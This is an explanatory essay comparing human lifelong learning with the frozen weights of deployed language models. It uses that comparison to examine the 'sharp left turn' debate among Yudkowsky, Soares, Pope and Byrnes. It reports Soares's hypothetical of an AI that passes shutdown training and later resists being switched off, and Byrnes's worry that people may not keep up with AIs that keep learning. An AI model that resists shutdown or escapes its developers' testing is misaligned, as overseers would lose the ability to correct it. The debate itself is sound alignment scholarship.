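# Lifelong learning in human brains and frozen weights in deployed language models

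## How people and deployed language models store what they learn

Lifelong learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills throughout an active life. People store a new skill mainly as lasting changes in the connections between their nerve cells, and adults continue to do this long after school. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly don't keep learning this way after release. Training sets the strengths of an LLM's internal connections, and the developer normally leaves them unchanged while the public uses the model. A released LLM can still adapt to what a user tells it, using the text currently in front of it and notes that it can look up later.

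This difference is relevant to a well-known argument about the risks of AI. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little change in their genes, and some writers use this history to forecast how far and how suddenly the abilities of AI systems could spread beyond their training. But those humans learned throughout their lives. It is not obvious that we can learn much from their example about a system with fixed connections, or that we could learn more from it about a system that kept learning.

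### A person learns a new program

A bookkeeper whose firm switches to accounting software she has never seen follows the manual on the first morning, holding each step in mind just long enough to carry it out. Over the next days she repeats the steps, makes mistakes and corrects them. This practice strengthens some of the connections between her neurons, called synapses, weakens others, and creates or removes a few. Neuroscientists call lasting change of this kind synaptic plasticity.

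The new memory is fragile at first. Consolidation is the process that makes it stable and connects it to what she already knows about ledgers and invoices. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes two brain regions that divide this work. The hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and in groups of neurons that overlap very little, so a new memory does not overwrite the old ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, adjusts its connections gradually. Many neuroscientists think that the brain replays recent memories, partly during sleep, and that the replay slowly builds them into the neocortex.

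After a few months of using a new program, a bookkeeper no longer opens the manual. She uses the shortcuts without thinking and can guess where an unfamiliar function sits in a menu. She did not have to relearn bookkeeping to learn the program. If she stops using it, the skill will fade, usually gradually. She learned while she worked, with no separate training period after which her skills were fixed.

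### A deployed model gets the same program

Now suppose that the firm gives the job to an LLM. An LLM is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of numbers, the weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, which makes it a rough counterpart of a synapse. The network handles text in tokens, pieces that are often a little shorter than a word, and it generates text by predicting one token after another. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the mathematics of this step, which in simplified form is:

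next token ~ p( · | last Δ tokens; θ*)

θ* stands for the weights as training left them, and Δ is the length of the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The sign ~ means that the program draws the next token at random from the probability distribution on the right. Information about the accounting software can enter this formula only through the weights and the last Δ tokens. If the weights are frozen, meaning that they do not change while the model is in use, new information can enter only through the tokens.

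So the firm loads the manual into the context window, together with the day's invoices and the error message from each failed attempt. As this material builds up, the model begins to use the right menu names and stops issuing a command that failed ten minutes before. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to a task from material in the context window without changing the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical window, and Transformer reports that several companies now offer one to two million, the larger of which holds roughly 25 novels. However long the window is, its contents are lost when the session closes, so the next morning the model starts again from the weights it had on the first day.

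The usual remedy is external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context. For example, the model might save the line "export the tax report before closing the month" at the end of the day, and the next session would open with that file in the context window. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own body. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a study of an agent that keeps its memory in files, points out that a file system sets no limit on what to keep. However, whatever the agent retrieves still has to fit in the context window.

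Notes of this kind help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment with an agent built on Mistral Large, whose weights stayed frozen throughout. The agent tried 97 tasks four times each. With no memory, it passed 6.4% of its attempts. A store of past experience raised that rate by 3.9 percentage points, and a store of instructions raised it by 10.6, to about 17%. On the strictest measure, passing the same task all four times, the three versions of the agent scored the same because of how the test was structured.

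*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general scheme. It describes a system's output as a draw from p( · | z, x), where x is the current input and z is an internal state that carries the effects of past experience, and it classifies systems by the part of z that experience can change. That part may be the text of the current session, which resets at the end, an external store, which persists between sessions, or the weights themselves. The paper calls a system "frozen" only if it adapts in none of these ways and treats each query afresh. Most commercial chatbots are not frozen in that sense, since they follow a conversation and many of them save notes about the user. Their weights are still frozen, however, and "frozen weights" is the narrower and more useful term for comparing them with people.

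Writers also disagree about what counts as continual learning. Broadly, it means updating persistently during deployment, gaining new abilities without destroying earlier ones. A 2026 series of posts, *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, rates an agent by how constantly it updates in this way, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge from the updates, and how well it avoids catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. By this standard, a saved file of instructions is a weak form of continual learning, and people are strong but imperfect continual learners.

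The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) applies the term only to learning that changes the weights. The reason is that someone can delete a saved document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. "In-weights learning" is a clearer name for this narrower sense.

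### From pretraining to replacement

A developer makes an LLM in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, which Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. The quantity that training reduces is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(actual next token | preceding tokens; θ)

summed over every position in the collection. The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Grammar, facts and the habits of programming languages all enter the weights in this way. If the makers of the accounting software had published its manual online before the developer gathered the text, some knowledge of that software probably enters too.

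The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model towards answers that people prefer when they compare several, or that pass an automatic check, such as correct sums or code that passes a test. This stage still changes the weights. Much of it aims at alignment, which means getting the system to safely pursue what its developers and users intend.

After training, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. During evaluation, the developer, and sometimes a state body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether the model will, for example, write malware or give useful help with a biological weapon. The results apply to public use because users get the same weights that were tested.

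The same article uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the cycle. Over months of use, people can correct the same error in their own code a hundred times without changing CodeBot's weights. Meanwhile, the developer may collect feedback, then train, evaluate and release a second version. If CodeBot's weights changed during use, each accepted or rejected suggestion would shift them a little, and after six months the users would have a model that no evaluator had examined.

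Developers therefore update a model's weights in steps, choosing when each update happens and what data goes into it. They do this partly because training is expensive. According to Krishnamurthy, training OpenAI's GPT-4 from scratch took 25,000 specialised chips 100 days and cost $100 million. Continuing from existing weights can save much of that, and mixing older material in with the new limits forgetting. Updating in steps also gives developers control. According to Transformer, if every conversation altered the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. One laboratory exception, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), is a model that edited its own weights and made small, so far unreplicated gains on maths problems.

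The firm's bookkeeper and model therefore improve on different schedules. The bookkeeper gets a little better most weeks. The model's notes may also improve from week to week, but the knowledge of the software in its weights stays the same until a new version replaces the old one. Every customer gets that version, which may have a great deal of new knowledge, while the bookkeeper's colleagues each have to learn the program for themselves.

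### Capabilities, alignment and the example of human evolution

Capability generalization is a system's ability to perform tasks or work in domains it was not trained on. Two 2022 essays made it central to a pessimistic case about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as broadly competent as people, would kill everyone. One item ends, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His colleague Nate Soares defended the same claim at more length in *A central AI alignment problem*.

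They expect that an AI will at some point become able to do things far outside its training, and that its skills will work there but the good behaviour it learned in training will not hold up. Soares calls this point the "sharp left turn". He has in mind a degree of generality that people have and chimpanzees lack, which he thinks an AI could reach without first redesigning itself.

The main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection shaped the human brain roughly as training shapes a network, since both are outer processes that keep whatever scores well. Selection produced brains general enough to put people on the Moon, although it had never rewarded anyone for building rockets. Those brains do not aim at genetic fitness.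 Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which in their world was enough to leave descendants. When people later came to understand heredity, they could have planned their lives around passing on their genes, but they invented condoms instead. Yudkowsky places the break from genetic fitness in the late burst of technology that brought contraception, rather than at the arrival of farming, which came some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise.

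Both men also explain why they expect the pattern to recur. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and experience corrects it whatever the believer wants. Many different kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same sound ways of reasoning, which Soares compares to a well into which the system slides. Goals get no such correction, because a great many of them would produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour only afterwards. In his fictional example, a company trains an AI in video games to let itself be switched off, and also trains it to answer moral questions correctly. The AI passes every test. Once it can reason about much wider matters, it starts to resist being switched off, since that would stop it from achieving whatever goal it has.

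Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is reasoning from a single case. He replies that it is the only case we have of an outer process producing general intelligence, and that it should outweigh examples where nothing of the kind happened. Soares lists the objections he usually hears: natural selection was a clumsy optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and culture may have given our species its advantage. He declines to debate them in the essay. A commenter on the essay asked whether raising a child would also count as a real example of intelligence being developed.

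Engineers learned the skills behind the Moon landing, rather than inheriting them in their genes, through years of school and work that changed their synapses. Books and teachers passed the results from one generation to the next. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of this debate, Steven Byrnes, who works on both neuroscience and AI safety, gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out with more and better permanent knowledge of mathematics than they had when they went in. The language models available when Byrnes wrote could build on their own ideas in that way only inside a context window, unless their developers trained them again.

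The comparison between people and deployed models depends on which stages of each are matched. Evolution might correspond to a model's training, in which case a person's working life corresponds to the model's use after release, and the model lacks the permanent changes that made the working life so productive. Or a person's years of learning might correspond to training. Choosing between these requires settling where and when each learner gains new abilities. A person's synapses keep changing throughout working life, and a model can gain abilities in training, within a session or from its notes. The choice also depends on whether the two cases would be alike if a model's weights kept changing after release.

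## The view that a human lifetime corresponds to training

People who use human history to forecast AI match it to a model's history in two main ways. Some match evolution to pretraining, and a lifetime of learning to in-context learning. Others match the genome to the code that engineers write to train a model, and a lifetime of learning to training itself.

The choice of analogy affects when we should expect capability generalization. If a lifetime corresponds to in-context learning, a model could gain broad new abilities during use, after its developer has finished testing it and with no change to its weights. If a lifetime corresponds to training, the new abilities should appear during training, when the developer can still pause, run tests and decide whether to release the model.

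### Evolution as pretraining

For language models, a standard picture of one learning process inside another appears in the GPT-3 paper. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe pretraining as an outer loop, which changes the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop. The inner loop runs in the network's activations, the temporary values that it computes while it processes a text. In their main experiments, the researchers gave GPT-3 a task with 10 to 100 worked examples and asked it to complete one more. One task was to remove random symbols from a word. The model did better with more examples, and larger models gained more from the added examples, although the weights stayed the same throughout. (Some writers use the names the other way round: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pretrained model the inner loop.)

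Evolution fits the outer loop fairly well. It is slow, acts on a genome that stays fixed during a lifetime, and produced brains that learn much faster than it does. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that an inner learning process can differ from the outer one, for example in its speed or the patterns it favours. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a difference when they argue that human brains came to learn things that selection had never rewarded.

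The same paper cautions that a problem new to the inner learner can still be familiar to the outer one, which has already trained on many similar problems. Brown and colleagues could not tell how often this happened in GPT-3. They thought the model probably learned to unscramble words, or to use an invented word, in context, but that its ability to translate had to come from pretraining. The comparison with rocket engineers holds only if a model learns something in context that pretraining had not already covered.

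In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution built the ability in. Karpathy said developers don't know how to rerun evolution, but by imitating internet text they can reach a starting point that also has a lot of knowledge and intelligence built in. He was wary of taking the comparison too far, and said the result is more like a ghost than an animal.

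Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse. Evolution therefore seems to supply a method of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining fills the weights with facts but also builds small circuits that do things like in-context learning. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and he would like to remove some of them and keep the problem-solving core.

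Patel also suggested that in-context learning relates to pretraining as a person's lifetime learning relates to evolution. He estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per training token. During use, it holds about 320 kilobytes per token of context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that this difference mattered. He compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory, which holds what a person has in mind at one moment. His comparison weakens Patel's analogy, because a lifetime of learning involves far more than working memory. Karpathy added that language models have no equivalent of the consolidation that happens while people sleep.

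According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that language models are blank slates in ways that people are not, and that in-context learning falls somewhere between short-term and long-term learning in people.

### The genome as training code

Patel's point about the size of the genome also suggests a different match. Three gigabytes cannot hold a trained brain, but they could hold a program that builds a brain and determines how it learns. Byrnes sets out this match in a table, with a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man as the AI:

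| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | All the code for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |
| Evolution | Perhaps an automated search over a few settings in the code |

On this view, evolution corresponds to a minor step that developers may skip. A model does most of its learning in training, just as a person does most of their learning after birth.

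### Pope's case that the human jump had its own causes

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) uses the correspondence between a human lifetime and training as an objection to the argument from evolution. The essay won first prize in the funder Open Philanthropy's contest on views about AI.

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation learn throughout their lives, and what they learned disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in how common various genes are. Humans follow the same cycle, except that culture passes part of each generation's learning to the next.

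He then estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture, then

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 100,000

so culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the sum counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although Pope thinks that the brain update is probably worth more. The conclusion doesn't need much precision. If he has overestimated by a factor of a thousand, culture is still 100 times faster.

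On this account, human brains improved smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient, but this had little effect until people could keep what they learned. The jump came when they stopped losing so much of that learning.

Pope argues that AI development contains no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run, rather than training billions of small models, deleting each one, and using the results to adjust a single design. He doubts that all the preliminary tuning of GPT-4 used even as much computing power as its final training run. Developers do usually train a new model from scratch and discard the work that went into the old one. But each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last, so reusing the old work would add relatively little.

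He restated the argument as a matter of probability in a debate with Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who had criticised the essay in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Let J be the jump in human abilities, and let G be the claim that general features of optimization cause such jumps, in AI as well as in evolution. How much J should raise our confidence in G depends on the ratio

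P(J | G) / P(J | not G)

Pope reads Soares as putting the top number near 1 and the bottom number near 0, which would make human history very strong evidence. Pope puts both near 1, arguing that culture would have produced the jump anyway. The ratio is then about 1, so human history gives no reason to change our minds about G.

Mowshowitz asked what we would think if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must give us some reason for concern. Pope answered that such a world would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. Mowshowitz is right that the likelihood ratio is probably above 1, but it need not be far above. Someone who is 80% confident that culture alone would have produced the jump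 in human abilities should use a ratio of at most 1.25, which is weak evidence. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how much of the jump culture explains. Pope's calculation makes it plausible that culture was enough, but doesn't rule out other causes.

Pope also rejects the argument about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares treat modern people as a system that evolution trained on the ancient savannah and that then misbehaved in the modern world. But a modern person's brain learns from modern experiences from the start. To Pope, contraception shows that the same learning system turns out differently when it trains on different data, which is much less surprising than an already trained system going wrong in new conditions.

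### What Pope expects from models that keep learning

Pope allows that progress could be rapid if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. For example, an AI might run fast cycles of biological experiments to improve at bioengineering. Seeking out new data is close to what continual learning would involve, and Pope gives several reasons to expect progress by this route to be less abrupt than the human jump.

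One implication is that no hidden store of wasted learning would be released all at once. Another is that an AI would need new data to become competent in a new field, much as a science stalls without new experiments. He attributes the breadth of human ability to each generation adding to what the next could learn from, and sees no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without similar growth in training data.

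In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes how a system can learn from its own output. A model makes many attempts at a task, and a judge, which might be a person, a test or another model, picks out the better ones. Training on those attempts improves the model, and the cycle repeats. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. In chess the rules always determine who won, so the cycle can continue for a very long time. In most fields the judge's scores eventually stop tracking real quality, and further cycles bring little benefit.

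He also thinks that people could study these gains as they happened. Researchers already have systems that learn online, updating as new data arrives, so they can test for problems before such systems become powerful. Pope considers self-chosen training data the riskier of his two routes, because feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values, but he expects the risk to be manageable.

Mowshowitz replied that an AI collecting its own training data looks a lot like people preparing lessons for their children, the mechanism that Pope says caused the human jump. Pope accepted that the two are moderately similar, but argued that the size of the risk depends on whether AI development also wastes a vast amount of learning, as evolution did.

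### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution works too differently from AI training to teach us much about it in detail. He still expects a sharp left turn, but his explanation doesn't involve evolution.

Ev is a demigod who designs living things. She is clever but cannot foresee everything. About 100,000 years ago she designs humans, with roughly the bodies and intelligence we have now, and she wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful algorithm for learning within a lifetime, and innate drives to steer it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when they are hungry. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

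People do many things that evolution did not select for. They eat ice cream, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some take Ozempic because they dislike their evolved appetite, and others take hormonal birth control. Almost nobody wants to maximize their genetic fitness for its own sake. If people did, Byrnes says, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

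In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for the future programmers of AGI, and a human lifetime of learning stands for an AGI's training. The 100,000 years stand for a period in which AGIs work things out for themselves without people understanding and approving each step. In the story, Ev's design does not change during that time. Her humans learned, and they used what they learned to create conditions unlike the ones in which she had tested them. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Ev had seen small examples, such as burrowing animals that slowly changed the soil they lived in, but nothing nearly as fast or strange as human history.

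Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that evolution should count as a success, since humans are not extinct and most still want children. Byrnes replies that the question of whether Ev would be pleased has no answer, because several different aims could have led her to the same design. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be too. The story is therefore a good argument that the outcome would be hard to predict, but a weaker one that it would be bad.

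Byrnes and Pope disagree about what caused the human jump. Pope emphasises that humans transmit ideas to each other far more efficiently than other animals do, and notes that language models can already take in ideas this way. Byrnes thinks transmission is one of three ingredients, because people also select the ideas that hold up and keep building on them. He argued in 2025 that publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree, so he thinks the AI counterpart of the human jump is still to come.

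Byrnes made the point more sharply in reply to a commenter who expected abilities to grow smoothly as developers used more computing power. He argued that humans progressed without anyone giving them bigger brains or better training data, whereas language models had improved over the previous six months because people had given them more layers, new data and new training methods. He therefore treats open-ended learning as a source of progress separate from scaling and from AIs doing AI research.

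He also doubts that the supply of data would limit such a system as much as Pope expects. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and published papers often contain useful data that no one has analysed. A system with good judgement could therefore make a lot of progress using existing evidence.

Byrnes would bet that the "sharp" transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. He also admits that Ev was an unusually absent supervisor, and that developers could watch, test and interrupt their systems. He takes that objection seriously, but doubts that people would keep up with AIs that were constantly finding new ideas and options.

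### Testing the matches against frozen weights

Neither match fits well with the fact that adults keep learning while a deployed model's weights stay frozen.

If evolution matches pretraining, the frozen weights correspond to the genome, which also stays fixed while a person learns, and lifetime learning corresponds to in-context learning. But what a model learns in context disappears at the end of the session, while a bookkeeper still knows in June what she learned in March and builds on it. The weights also hold much that people are not born with, such as French and the rules of bookkeeping.

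A single session may be closer to the life of an animal without culture. In Pope's account, each such animal starts afresh and learns a great deal, which is lost when it dies. Saved notes, or a developer's decision to train the next model on old sessions, would then correspond to culture. This comparison poses a problem for Pope's claim that AI development wastes little learning. The claim is convincing for training, but a popular model goes through a huge number of sessions between releases, and he would need to show separately that those sessions contain little worth keeping. That depends on how much models really learn in context, which Brown and colleagues left open.

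If a human lifetime corresponds to training, synapses correspond to weights, and both change during learning. The correspondence fails at release, when the weights are frozen, because nothing similar happens to a person. Byrnes acknowledges this in his version of the view, which is about future AGI. The "trained" AGIs he describes would, like adult humans, never really stop learning, so they differ from a chatbot with frozen weights.

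The two matches therefore preserve different parts of the evolutionary argument:

| Step in the argument | If evolution matches pretraining | If a lifetime matches training |
|---|---|---|
| A simple outer process can produce a general learner | Kept. Pretraining has already produced in-context learning | Mostly set aside. Engineers write the learning code, and each childhood is a separate example of training |
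| The learner then gains wide new abilities without a redesign | Kept, but only within a session or as far as notes can carry it | Kept for training. It stops at release if the weights are frozen |
| The gain is sudden | Kept only if sessions contain a lot of useful learning that currently goes to waste | Weakened by Pope's account of culture. Byrnes keeps it for the first AI with all three ingredients |
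| Goals that worked in the old conditions fail in the new ones | Kept. The same weights meet unfamiliar situations | Weakened, because modern people trained on modern experience. Ev's surprise keeps a milder version |

For models with frozen weights, a human lifetime corresponds better, on the whole, to training, because most of a model's lasting learning happens then. This implies that the main gains should appear before release, when developers can test for them. Pope and Byrnes could both accept this about current models. Their disagreement matters most for a model that keeps learning after release. Such a model would fit the human case much better, but it would also gain abilities after its developers had tested it. Pope would expect those gains to be gradual and limited by the data the model could gather. Byrnes would expect them to compound, as long as the model could store its new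 understanding permanently, which he thinks requires changing its weights.

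## The view that only changed weights can hold new understanding

Byrnes thinks that notes and a long context window can keep a frozen model informed, but that it can gain a new way of understanding something only if its weights change. If he is right, people and deployed models differ in kind, and better notes will not remove the difference. Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton hold related views, though they came to the question from outside the debate about evolution. Patel reached his view by trying to use the models at work, and Sutskever and Sutton are AI researchers.

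### Information and understanding

In 2026, Byrnes began this part of his case with programs that keep improving for as long as they train. Examples are the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari video games in 2013, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Both use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward such as the score. Each has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently adjusting its weights afterwards. Byrnes puts the brain's learning within a lifetime in the same broad family, although he presents that as his own view of the neuroscience.

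These programs start with random weights and can become experts without any expert games to copy. What they learn late builds on what they learned early. Byrnes complains that people who discuss LLMs often focus on the much smaller problem of a model losing track of information, so they propose longer context windows or better ways of searching saved notes. He replies that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert in some field. Likewise, he says, no context window could turn GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, into GPT-5.

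The GPT-2 example is the weaker of the two. GPT-2 was a small model that learned poorly from its context, so it is a bad guide to what a strong model could do with good notes. Another of Byrnes's thought experiments is more relevant. He imagines a new field of science, wildly different from anything in the training data, and a strong model with a giant textbook on that field in its context window. He asks whether the model could understand, criticise and extend the field, and answers "absolutely not".

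He uses this answer to assess Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his thought experiment, human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Frozen models in the same position would have to write the new textbooks and then learn from them, and if Byrnes is right about the textbook, they would fail to learn from them. He accepts that future LLMs might match what the human geniuses could do in a minute, because in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

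These are intuitions, and nobody has run either experiment. A person who read the textbook in an afternoon couldn't extend the field either. People succeed after months of exercises and mistakes. Byrnes argues that those months change their synapses, and that nothing equivalent happens in a frozen model. To show that context cannot fill that role, he needs an argument about what a frozen network can compute.

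### A frozen copy of a learner

Suppose that a researcher records a deep Q network while it learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of updates. The researcher then trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, to predict each next move in the recording. This is the same method that pretraining uses to predict the next token. Finally, the researcher freezes the transformer and lets it play by repeatedly choosing a likely next move. The two systems then work as follows:

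learner: move ~ π( · | screen; wₜ), then wₜ₊₁ = U(wₜ, what just happened)

imitator: move ~ p( · | last Δ tokens; θ*)

Here wₜ stands for the learner's weights after t updates, and U is the rule that changes them. The learner's skill is in wₜ, which changes with every update, while the imitator's weights θ* never change. The imitator may copy both a beginner and an expert well, because it saw both in the recording. But to go on improving as the learner would, it has to reproduce the effect of a very large number of updates using only its activations, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice.

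He supports this by comparing hypothesis spaces, the sets of rules that learning methods could in principle arrive at. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every possible computer program. The real learner is one of those programs, so the method would find it with enough data, but no real computer could carry the method out. A transformer's hypothesis space is much narrower, containing only what a transformer can compute in a forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network. Training finds the candidate closest to the learner, but even that candidate may be a poor match.

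Byrnes doubts that developers could find good learning algorithms by searching for them directly. He argues that each candidate takes so much compute to run that even ambitious searches cover only about 100 bits of choices. A dozen typed characters hold about that much information, and the source code of a learning algorithm contains far more.

Byrnes applies the argument to a man called Joe. A model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of learning introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years on a field that nobody has yet written about.

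The argument works best against the idea that a model could learn to learn simply by copying people who learn. It has less force against current products, because developers also train LLMs with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. Byrnes adds that even 10,000 forward passes of written reasoning would change nothing. This seems hasty, because a model that writes down intermediate results and rereads them can carry out computations that no single pass could, much as the fixed circuits of a computer can run any program that fits in its memory. So frozen weights do not by themselves rule out a learning process that takes place in the notes. Whether a model can run such a process well depends on its training, and thought experiments cannot settle it.

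There is also some direct evidence against this view. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the recorded learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs, and reported that the frozen transformer improved at new tasks within its context. Byrnes hesitates to take the result at face value, and the tasks were very simple compared with a scientific field. He also says his conclusion does not imply that LLMs are dumb or that they could never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

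### Bayesian inference and distillation

One reader of Byrnes's argument replied that in-context learning may approximate Bayesian inference. This is the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Researchers have conjectured that ordinary training also approximates this rule. If training and learning in context both approximate it, it is not obvious why learning in context should be so much weaker.

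Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can do only as well as its hypothesis space allows. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever data follow. He thinks the true hypothesis, the learner itself, lies far outside what a transformer can represent. He had no opinion on whether in-context learning is otherwise a good approximation. The reader suggested that it might instead work well at first and then run out of capacity, perhaps before the context window is full. On either account, a model should do well on material close to its training and stop improving on sufficiently strange material, however much of it there is.

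The same reader proposed getting around the limit by letting the model learn what it can in context, using the results to write new training data, training the model on that data, and repeating. Each round would start from weights that already hold the previous round's results, so the model might reach ideas it couldn't before. Researchers call moving the results into the weights "distillation". Another commenter pointed to work that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network turns a document into a small change to a model's weights almost instantly.

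Byrnes replied that such a loop might or might not work, but that any continual learning would come from the program that assembles the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. The reply is consistent but concedes a lot, because if distillation works, the limit he describes applies to a model only while its developer keeps the weights frozen. He called ideas like Sakana's "cool" but said they were not continual learning in his sense, which includes gaining new ways of understanding the world.

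A loop that trains on its own conclusions also trains on its own mistakes, so something has to sort the good results from the bad.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that any open-ended process of improvement has to generate new variations, select the better ones, and accumulate them, so that later variations build on earlier successes. Evolution does this with genes, and science does it with ideas, which people propose, test and write into textbooks for the next generation to extend. He calls a system's ability to do all this by itself autonomous learning.

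LLMs clearly generate new combinations of the ideas they take in, and in huge quantities. Byrnes says that without people to choose among the results, this can end in a proliferation of nonsense, such as misleading AI-generated pictures filling up search results.

Selection can rely on new evidence, such as an experiment, or on what Byrnes calls discernment, the sense that an idea is plausible, consistent and compatible with what is already known. Evolution uses only new evidence. Human mathematicians have relied mostly on discernment, since they built modern mathematics without proof assistants, the programs that check every step of a formal proof. AI systems such as AlphaProof use a proof assistant to check their proofs, just as AlphaZero used the rules of chess to determine the results of its games. Byrnes points out that no equivalent exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

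He imagines a cynic replying that those are exactly the fields that make little progress. He accepts there is some truth in this, but says most intellectual progress mixes evidence with discernment. Researchers use discernment to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

Byrnes claims that selection in LLMs does not accumulate, not that LLMs lack discernment. A chatbot can give a decent opinion on whether an idea is plausible, and models often notice errors in their own reasoning. But a person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field leave known errors out of the next textbook. A released model that notices a mistake keeps the correction only in its context until developers train it again. However, an agent that edits its own notes can delete an error, so this part of the case depends on his earlier claim that notes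 cannot hold real understanding.

Pope's cycle of attempting, judging and training depends on a partly overlapping condition. He says there must be a "generator-discriminator gap", meaning that the system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose that the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, and that the judge's scores have a correlation r with true quality. If the model makes 100 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, that attempt will on average be about

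2.5 × r

standard deviations better than a typical attempt. With a perfect judge the gain is 2.5 standard deviations, and with r = 0.2 it is only half of one. As training removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining attempts become harder to tell apart, so r will tend to fall and the gains will shrink.

Byrnes thinks Pope still underrates human discernment, because it can improve without an answer key. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are sound and important, so in the calculation their r stays high as the problems get harder. Pope allows that a model's judgement might improve as it gets better at generating, so he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how far a system can raise its own standards without outside checks. People can do this, at least in communities that argue and run experiments. We can't infer from that whether an LLM training on its own judgements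 would do the same or become more confident in its errors.

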